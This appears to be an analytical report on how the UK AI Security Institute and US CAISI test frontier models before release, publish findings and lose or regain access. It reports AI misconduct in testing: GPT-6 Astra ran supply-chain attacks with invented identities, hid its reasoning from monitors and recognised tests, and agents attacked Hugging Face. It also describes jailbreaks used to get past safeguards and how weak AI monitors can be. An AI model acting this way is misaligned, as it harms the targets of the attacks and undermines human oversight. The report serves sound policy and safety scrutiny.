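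A short test tends to understate what a model can do. An agent may need many attempts at a long hacking task, and each attempt uses time and computing power. AISI has found that agents' measured ability changes when evaluators raise the cap on the agents' computing power. Its work with the security company Irregular also found that evaluators need large budgets to understand how well recent models can hack. An attacker can spend months on a released model, so a few days of testing may miss abilities the attacker will find.

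After testing a model, the institute shares the results with the developer. NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one aim of CAISI's agreements, and Narayan told MPs that AISI assesses safeguards and suggests mitigations. Some exchange at this stage is useful because the developer may spot incorrect settings in the tests and needs time to fix weaknesses before anyone describes them in public.

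The developer can also use this exchange to argue for gentler wording. Neither institute has published a standard clause setting out how long a developer may comment, whether it can insist on deletions or who settles a disagreement. The public terms therefore don't show how much control developers have over the text. Letting a developer correct errors would do little harm, but letting it approve the text would make the report much less independent.

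Confidentiality protects both developers and institutes. Developers want to keep their methods and release plans from competitors, and the June order promises "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual property" protections. Institutes keep their exact test questions secret because a company that knew them in advance could train a model to do well on them without making it any safer. This is a decent reason to withhold the questions, but a weaker one for withholding the basic terms of access, such as the length of the test.

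### Refused and delayed access

AISI has had gaps in its access to unreleased models since its early days. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let it test a model before release. Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to that. But Google later told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release in March 2025.

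Access had improved a great deal by 2026. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time that AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, which can be true only of the period after Politico's 2024 report. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to expand access in coordination with the US government. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the model had gone to "US vetting organisations". This probably means vetted customers, although the phrase suggests rival testers.

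British officials were already worried about losing access. The Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of that risk the month before, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had refused access at Washington's request, but they had no confirmation.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A US official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and described this as its policy for every new frontier model, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report called it a change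 of policy (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Business Standard).

The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. That fits the official's account only if American agencies had finished with Astra first. Alternatively, the policy may have been new, or officials may have applied it unevenly.

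Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is clearly known not to have had access to in this episode. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, but it was not confirmed whether the companies had withheld Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. There is no public evidence that OpenAI withheld a model from AISI.

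The White House reversed its request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Narayan confirmed the change in a speech the next day and credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

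The claim that AISI's access is under threat comes from *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion article of 17 November. The claim refers to the September request, and the article reports no new refusal. It puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had released that model on 1 September, almost six weeks before the reversal. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test "the latest generation of models" but did not mention Mythos 5.1 by name.

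Cavanaugh and Camilleri are right that AISI can no longer take early access for granted. It now needs developers' goodwill and the US government's tolerance, and it lost some access in September even though its relations with the companies seemed good. In an April 2024 agreement, the American institute promised to share access to models with its British partner, but the White House still asked companies to withhold it.

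### Embedded evaluators

Some developers have offered outsiders another form of access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

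An evaluator who works inside a company could follow a model during training and internal use, whereas a pre-deployment test usually comes later. Earlier access is a serious advantage, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. An embedded evaluator might also notice that the company had ignored a warning or chosen a test that would make its model look good.

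Private testers have access that governments sometimes lack. METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research, but AISI had no pre-release access to the model. METR is American, so a White House request to keep models from foreign governments would not affect it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list competition from American non-profits among the pressures on AISI.

These arrangements also depend on companies' goodwill. A pledge gives an evaluator no legal right to stay, and its value depends on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish. A company could also offer embedded access to a friendly organisation and then cite it as a reason to give a government institute less. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September, which provides for outside auditors, has a similar weakness. The administration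 has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

An institute has some advantages over a private evaluator embedded in a company. It can use classified knowledge, compare models from several companies and warn ministers directly. The best arrangement might be to place government testers inside the companies, but neither pledge guarantees that AISI or CAISI staff can work there.

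### Goodwill and independence

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. An engineer can admit a weakness to AISI without handing evidence to an enforcer, and the company's lawyers have less reason to check every answer. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied models without safeguards and other internal material that no British or American law required them to share. By contrast, both companies voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents that it found insufficient.

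This comparison has limits. The AI Office was asking about safety after serious incidents, when any company would be cautious, whereas AISI was helping the companies improve their products. The Commission has not yet compelled any company to give it access to a model, so there is no forced evaluation to compare with a voluntary one. A law could also set a minimum and leave companies free to share more. The main uncertainty is whether they would still share more with a tester they had come to see as an enforcer.

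Critics argue that a tester that can lose access has a reason to be lenient. If AISI published a harsh report, it might lose access to the next model and much of its influence. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which could mean that the company values expert testing or that it is comfortable with this particular tester.

AISI's publications show little sign that it goes easy on AI developers. It has published a way to break the best-defended models and reported on unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It also does not seem to have delayed unfavourable findings to please OpenAI. On 28 September, four days after Politico revealed the White House request, it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

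Publications are only partial evidence, because a lenient tester might choose easier tests, drop an awkward result or soften a sentence after the developer complained, and outsiders would not see it. The best check would be to compare AISI's drafts with the published reports, or its results with those of an equally skilled tester whose access the company could not block.

The clearest cases of interference came from the US government, which told CAISI to stop publishing assessments and asked companies to keep models from AISI. There is no comparable public evidence of a company cutting off an institute because of a critical report. The White House request is a better explanation than retaliation for why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 while AISI was publicly discussing the misbehaviour of Mythos 5.

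A Commons committee has called for a British legal right of access, which would protect AISI from losing access if it displeased a developer. It would offer less protection against pressure from the US government. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and British law required the company to hand it over, the company could avoid the conflict by releasing the model later in Britain, or not at all.

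## What happens after an institute finds a problem

When AISI or CAISI finds a problem, it tells the developer privately, and the developer decides what to do. No UK or US federal law requires the developer to fix the problem or to delay a release because of it. The institute can also brief other parts of government and publish its findings. The developer may describe these findings in its system card, the document on a model's tests and risks that usually accompanies a release.

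| Step | Who decides | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The institute | No, the developer can ignore it |
| Repair | The developer | No |
| Retest | The developer, which has to supply the repaired version, and the institute | No |
| Briefing to security agencies and ministers | The institute and its ministry | No, though a minister or agency may have powers of its own |
| Mention in the system card | The developer | No British or federal American law requires it |
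| Publication | The institute, unless its government intervenes | No |

In the EU, the Commission could follow up a finding with an order under the AI Act.

### Repairs after government tests

The best-documented repairs come from the companies' work with the institutes in 2025, which AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic all described that September.

OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer it was working on and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

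AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies.

Anthropic gave a similar account. Government testers had got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic closed that gap. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the usual filters missed them. Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack rather than just that jailbreak.

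These cases are good evidence that private reports lead to fixes. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and neither institute publishes a list of the faults that developers left unfixed. Developers also had their own reasons to fix these faults, since a flaw in a filter embarrasses the company and fixing it rarely delays a product.

Safeguards improved over this period. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. Developers also run their own tests and hire private testers, so AISI isn't solely responsible for the improvement.

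Fixes need to be retested because a fix that stops one version of an attack may fail against a slightly different one. OpenAI retries old jailbreaks on its new models and adds new automated attacks. An institute can retest independently only if the developer gives it the repaired version and enough time.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first time the company had given a model that rating. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It then judged the protections sufficient and began the rollout on 3 September.

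AISI had tested whether a pre-release version of Astra would keep to its assigned targets during difficult hacking exercises. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models producing the responses to Astra's actions.

Astra sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers and first made useful contributions to win their trust. It also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

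OpenAI knew about this by 3 September at the latest, when it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card includes AISI's finding that Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in only 2 of 500. The card's list of later changes does not mention the finding, so OpenAI almost certainly included it from the start. The date on which AISI first told OpenAI is not public.

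AISI published higher figures on 28 September. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It is unclear why Astra's rate was more than double the rate in the system card. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, and those experiments may have used different settings.

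The finding does not seem to have affected the release. OpenAI's leadership approved the launch on the advice of an internal safety group, which had a confidential report on the safeguards. OpenAI attributed the earlier delays to its own assessment of Astra's hacking ability and to the attack on Hugging Face. It also added a system that monitors the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised ones. This is a sensible response to the behaviour AISI saw, but OpenAI based the system on one it already used internally and did not present it as a response to AISI. Private discussions between AISI and OpenAI may have influenced some detail of the safeguards.

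OpenAI also had reasons to discount the result. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, and the model often suspected that it was in a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed this, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it might do outside a test. AISI replied that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

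OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. In one modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because a model may behave well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others. This is a strong reason to have someone other than the developer design some of the tests.

At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope but did not mention AISI's result. Socket, a software security company, criticised the omission in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket has a commercial interest in the subject, but its criticism is fair.

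AISI also gave OpenAI findings about how hard Astra would be to monitor. Developers often look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, but Astra could do much more than Sol without writing its reasoning down. AISI estimated that Astra could solve maths problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty this way, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra could also control the wording of its written reasoning far better than Sol could.

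OpenAI found the same decline in its tests but released Astra anyway, arguing that the model was better behaved overall. AISI did not have time to finish the tests that would have shown whether Astra, working as an agent, could use these abilities to evade a monitor.

### Security agencies and ministers

A finding can also help the people a model might be used against. In late 2026 AISI tested Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a well-defended company network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber defence, had helped review the range's security. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

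Both models beat AISI's hardened cyber range in every run they completed, but Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The range had no human defenders, and AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards.

AISI published the result on 1 December, and the NCSC issued advice alongside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the NCSC urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and take offline any old systems they cannot protect. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that the advice was not new, only more urgent. It is not binding, but organisations can act on it even if the developer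 changes nothing.

Prime Minister Burnham received the findings before he spoke to MPs about AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI, WSOC-TV reported. He also announced that human control of AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. It is hard to say how much the findings influenced him, because an AI-enabled cyberattack had also just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions.

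By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks, so the briefing to the prime minister came too late to affect the launch. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. It is not known whether AISI had finished the test before the release, so we can't conclude that OpenAI ignored a warning.

### Delays that companies chose

On 28 September, the day AISI published its figures on Astra, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and to the difficulty of balancing the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour.

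There is no public evidence that AISI tested GPT-6.1 Astra or asked OpenAI to hold it back. OpenAI's internal tests and its incidents that summer are enough to explain why it did so. AISI had found unauthorised behaviour in the previous model, and OpenAI had known about it for almost four weeks, so the finding may still have made OpenAI's researchers more cautious.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company would wait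 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

Anthropic planned to use the delay to protect its model weights against theft and to move staff into safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that well over 100 people would move. Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, but smaller research projects would continue during the delay.

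These decisions went further than any known response to a government test. A company can act on a vague worry, without the evidence and procedure a regulator usually needs, but it can reverse its decision just as freely. Anthropic alone will judge whether it has made enough progress by January, and OpenAI can release GPT-6.1 Astra whenever it likes. Amodei considers voluntary commitments inadequate and wants regulators to be able to stop the training or release of a model that fails safety requirements.

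### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, according to DW. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers.

The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, as eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* recounts.

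The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had not received a detailed written explanation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved, Newsday reported. During the same period, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

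The case shows that a government can act very quickly on a suspected problem. CAISI looks for safeguard weaknesses of this kind, but there is no public evidence that it found this one or recommended the order. An export order is a crude way to deal with a faulty safeguard, since this one took the model away from everyone, including people who were using it to defend their systems.

### Influence without a veto

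Supporters argue that the institutes do not need a veto because they can influence developers through reputation, government purchasing and access to ministers. The evidence that reputation influences developers is mixed. Developers repair faults that testers could later describe in public, and OpenAI printed AISI's unflattering result in its system card. But OpenAI also left the result out of the launch announcement and kept selling the model. Publication puts little pressure on a developer that can disclose the finding first, in a long technical document that few customers read.

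A company may benefit from a reputation for caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after it listed on the stock market. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish a company for slowing down.

Governments could put strong pressure on developers by refusing to buy models that an institute had not tested, or that had failed its tests. Neither AISI nor CAISI controls such purchases, and no developer is known to have lost a contract because of a finding by either body.

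The clearest example of procurement pressure on an AI developer came from a dispute over limits on the use of its models, not from test results. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and broad domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). A government can therefore use its purchasing power to push a developer to be less cautious as well as more cautious.

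Access to ministers matters most if the minister can act on the information. Burnham can telephone a chief executive, raise the subject at the G20 or propose a law, but no AI law lets him stop a release. CAISI reports to the US commerce secretary, who had a usable power in June, yet its evaluations apparently had little influence.

Institutes have persuaded developers to repair safeguards, but no developer is publicly known to have held back a model because an institute objected to its release. Such a decision would be the real test of an institute's influence. It may have happened privately, because a developer that drops a feature or postpones a launch after a private warning has little reason to announce it.

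## What institutes publish and how they state uncertainty

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes much more of its work than CAISI does. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists dozens of posts since February 2024, including assessments of single models, comparisons of many models, free software and studies of testing methods. CAISI publishes technical guidance and a few evaluations, mostly of Chinese models. In both countries, developers and officials receive details that the public never sees.

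### What outsiders can see

An AISI post about a model usually gives the model's scores, describes the kind of task and explains roughly how AISI ran the tests. It rarely includes the exact tasks or full transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. Without transcripts, outsiders must trust the institute to have checked whether a good score came from cheating or a bad one from a broken test environment.

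AISI has become more willing to name models. Its first technical post, in May 2024, labelled them with colours, so readers could compare the scores but not tell whose models they belonged to. By spring 2026 it was naming models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in its titles.

AISI also releases many of its tools for free. It published Inspect, its framework for running tests, in April 2024 and a collection of dozens of ready-made tests that November. Anyone can read the code and run those tests on a model they can use. But AISI's most striking results come from custom-built cyber ranges that outsiders can't run.

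### Why the institutes withhold details

Publishing some details would help attackers. If AISI published a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons, people could use it before the developer fixed the safeguard. Software researchers usually report a flaw privately and publish it after it is fixed. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC explored how far that practice suits AI safeguards. It probably suits them only in part. A software flaw tends to have a definite fix, but a developer may block one jailbreak and remain open to similar ones, so there may be no clear point at which to publish. While the flaw stays secret, outsiders cannot judge how serious it is, and other developers may not know to look for it.

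Omitting technical details from a publication may also protect people less than it once did. In October 2026, AISI tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents become good at this, many people will be able to rebuild a dangerous tool from a paper that omits its code.

Publication can also spoil a test, even if no developer trains a model on the questions, because a model might learn to recognise the test. In April 2026, AISI reported on a trial in which it ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model trained on detailed descriptions of AISI's test environments might recognise them even more easily.

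If an institute keeps a test secret, nobody outside can check whether its tasks are sensible or its scoring is right. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing tests it no longer uses, or by letting another institute run the current ones.

Institutes can reasonably protect developers' commercial secrets, but readers of a report may then not know how the tested version of a model differs from the one on sale. A developer could also use commercial confidentiality as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

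National security is the strongest reason to withhold some results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when the institute was founded, argued that some evaluations require such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may reveal what the testers know about building one. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that, for this kind of reason, it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives".

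National security is also the easiest reason for withholding results to abuse, since outsiders cannot tell whether a withheld detail is dangerous or just embarrassing. Legislators with security clearance could read the full results and check whether the public summary is fair. Independent scientists still could not check the work, but this would be better than letting the officials who ran the test decide alone what to withhold.

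### How much CAISI publishes

NIST counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026, but CAISI had published only about five of them. The first two were joint reports with AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. CAISI then published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025, of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed that summer.

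Five of these seven reports are about Chinese open-weight models, including all those published since the start of 2025. NIST gives a larger total of evaluations but doesn't list the models, and each evaluation it counts may not correspond to one report. But CAISI has agreements to test the unreleased models of five American developers, so Chinese models almost certainly make up a much larger share of its publications than of its work.

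CAISI publishes detailed accounts of weaknesses in Chinese models and hardly any of weaknesses in American ones, which distorts the public picture. It has ordinary reasons for this imbalance. It can test an open-weight model without any company's permission, it has no confidential material from the developer to protect, and assessing foreign systems is one of its official tasks.

In its 2025 DeepSeek report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. That difference is large and worth knowing, but in December 2025 AISI's testers were still getting past the safeguards of every system they tried. The comparison can therefore easily mislead readers into thinking that American safeguards are solid.

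The later reports are more useful for measuring how far Chinese models trail. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across several subjects. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covered only hacking and used its own tests, so the two figures do not contradict each other. In July 2026 the institutes jointly found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed American models on hacking. They called the assessment preliminary, meaning that later tests might change the result.

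### Claude Mythos Preview and the problem of ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a cyber range that imitated a corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in three of them. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts.

The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. One success would have been enough to show that it could carry out the whole attack under AISI's conditions, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed.

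Statisticians express this kind of doubt as an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of attempts. If p is the share of successes and n the number of attempts, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10, which gives limits of about 11% and 60%. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate.

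| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April) | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 (May) | 60% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 40 (hypothetical) | 30% | 18–45% |
| 24 of 40 (hypothetical) | 60% | 45–74% |

The April and May intervals overlap a great deal, but that does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If both versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts were bound to succeed, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes between the versions about 37% of the time. The counts are therefore compatible with a big improvement, a small one or none.

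AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. It stopped at ten, which is understandable given the cost of long attacks. It has since released a tool called optstop, which continues testing only where the results are not yet precise enough.

AISI's findings from May give good reason to believe that models were getting better at hacking, and they are stronger evidence than the change from three in ten to six in ten. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

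The interval also covers only chance variation across a limited number of attempts, not the larger uncertainty about how closely the range resembles a real company's network. AISI cautioned that its range had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It later built a hardened range, Zero Energy, to resemble such a network more closely.

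Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations because, it said, the model was so capable at hacking. This was cautious, but it also advertised the model's power. AISI's test gave outsiders a reason to believe the claim, though it did not confirm everything Anthropic had said about the model. The model took over a simulated company network, but the network had no defenders and seven other attempts failed. A newspaper that reported only the takeover would have been accurate but would have omitted both limitations.

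### How a finding becomes hype

Hype makes a finding look stronger or broader than the test supports. A writer can hype a finding even with accurate numbers, by leaving out the test conditions or presenting the best result as typical.

In a December 2026 headline, Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had cracked Britain's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours. The typical time was about 15 hours, so this was apparently one of the model's fastest runs. The headline also didn't mention that safeguards were disabled and that there were no human defenders. A reader might reasonably have concluded that any customer could use the model to break into a well-protected company within hours.

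The German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) presented an AISI finding under the claim that models are learning to deceive their testers. AISI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of runs that it was in a test, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A model that recognises a test has an opportunity to deceive, but it may not change its behaviour. To show deception, testers would need to find that the model behaved differently when it believed that nobody was testing it.

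Governments can also use their test results to promote their own industries. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented it as proof that American AI dominates. CAISI's measurements may still have been sound.

Companies have a milder version of the same incentive. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the repairs they made in 2025 are valuable because they include some details nobody else had disclosed, but they are also flattering because every problem they describe was fixed. A reader may conclude that the government has approved the model, although neither AISI nor CAISI issues approvals.

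### How concealment works

Concealment means withholding, without good reason, information that would change the public's view of a finding. It can be deliberate, but carelessness and bureaucracy have much the same effect on the reader.

The simplest way for an institute to withhold findings is to publish nothing. The clearest case is the White House's instruction to CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments, because it covered public assessments in general, not only the dangerous details in them. If CAISI tests an American model and publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, found one that the developer fixed, or found one that remains, and each possibility would justify a different reaction.

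According to a letter of September 2026 published by UK Parliament, a committee asked in July to meet AISI and waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be unavailable. The committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Poor administration is the most likely explanation, and nothing suggests that AISI was hiding a finding. But meetings like this provide much of the accountability for a body without a statute, so a slow reply weakens one of the few checks on it.

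Vague answers give the public little information. For example, Narayan repeatedly gave the British government's count of tested models as "over 30". This was probably true each time, but a figure with a date and a definition would have been more informative and no more dangerous to publish.

Some caution about publishing is justified, because an institute that releases every early result may cause hype. AISI was still running experiments when OpenAI published its first figures on GPT-6 Astra, so waiting a few weeks for the fuller results was reasonable. Readers can best tell caution from concealment if the institute announces what it is withholding, why, and when it will reconsider.

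### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's most widely reported statement of 2026 was a warning about the future, which no test could settle. On 29 November its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

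The letter drew on three years of AISI tests and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers, according to Inc. Russia. It was mainly about the use of AI to develop more AI. If models did enough of this work, they might eventually build better successors without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement.

The directors had several figures showing that companies were moving in this direction. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved substantial help from AI, though Anthropic had not recorded fully autonomous development of a new model. At OpenAI, each researcher directed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work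 in September would have cost roughly twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

ai-monitor adds that OpenAI's agents completed almost half of their research tasks lasting several hours without help. METR estimated from internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before as a result.

These figures show heavy use of AI in research, but they measure different things. The number of hours agents work does not show what they achieved, because an agent can spend many hours on experiments that lead nowhere. Anthropic's 26% depends on what counts as leading a task. METR's estimate comes closest to measuring whether progress has accelerated, but is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

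The second half of the argument concerned oversight, people's ability to see what the models are doing and correct it. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. Automatic monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of their work, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. ai-monitor does not give the period over which the system flagged the records, so the number of alerts a reviewer would face in a day cannot be calculated from these figures.

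Reviewers can use a small sample to limit how many serious cases there could be, if they choose it at random. Suppose they read 50 flagged records and find nothing serious. At 95% confidence, the true share of serious cases could still be almost 6%, or nearly 6,000 in every 100,000 records. If the reviewers instead read the 50 most alarming records, they are more likely to catch the worst cases but can't estimate the total this way.

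Companies increasingly use AI to check AI because people cannot read everything. AISI tested how well this works by asking GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor another model. Astra missed 19% of known rule violations, and 51% when it could also see the other model's written reasoning. This is surprising because the extra information should have helped. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that persuaded the monitor, but the two percentages alone are not enough to confirm this.

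This evidence makes the warning plausible, because companies are handing more work to AI, people check only a tiny part of it, and at least one strong model is an unreliable checker. The evidence cannot show how quickly the problem will grow, or whether better monitoring will arrive in time. The directors named some things that could slow progress, including shortages of computing power and training data, and models' poor ability to interpret ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments.

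### From the letter to the headlines

The prime minister's office put the four-page letter from the AI Security Institute's directors online at 3.24pm on 30 November, the day after they wrote it. Burnham gave evidence that day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and followed up in writing that evening (Burnham 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

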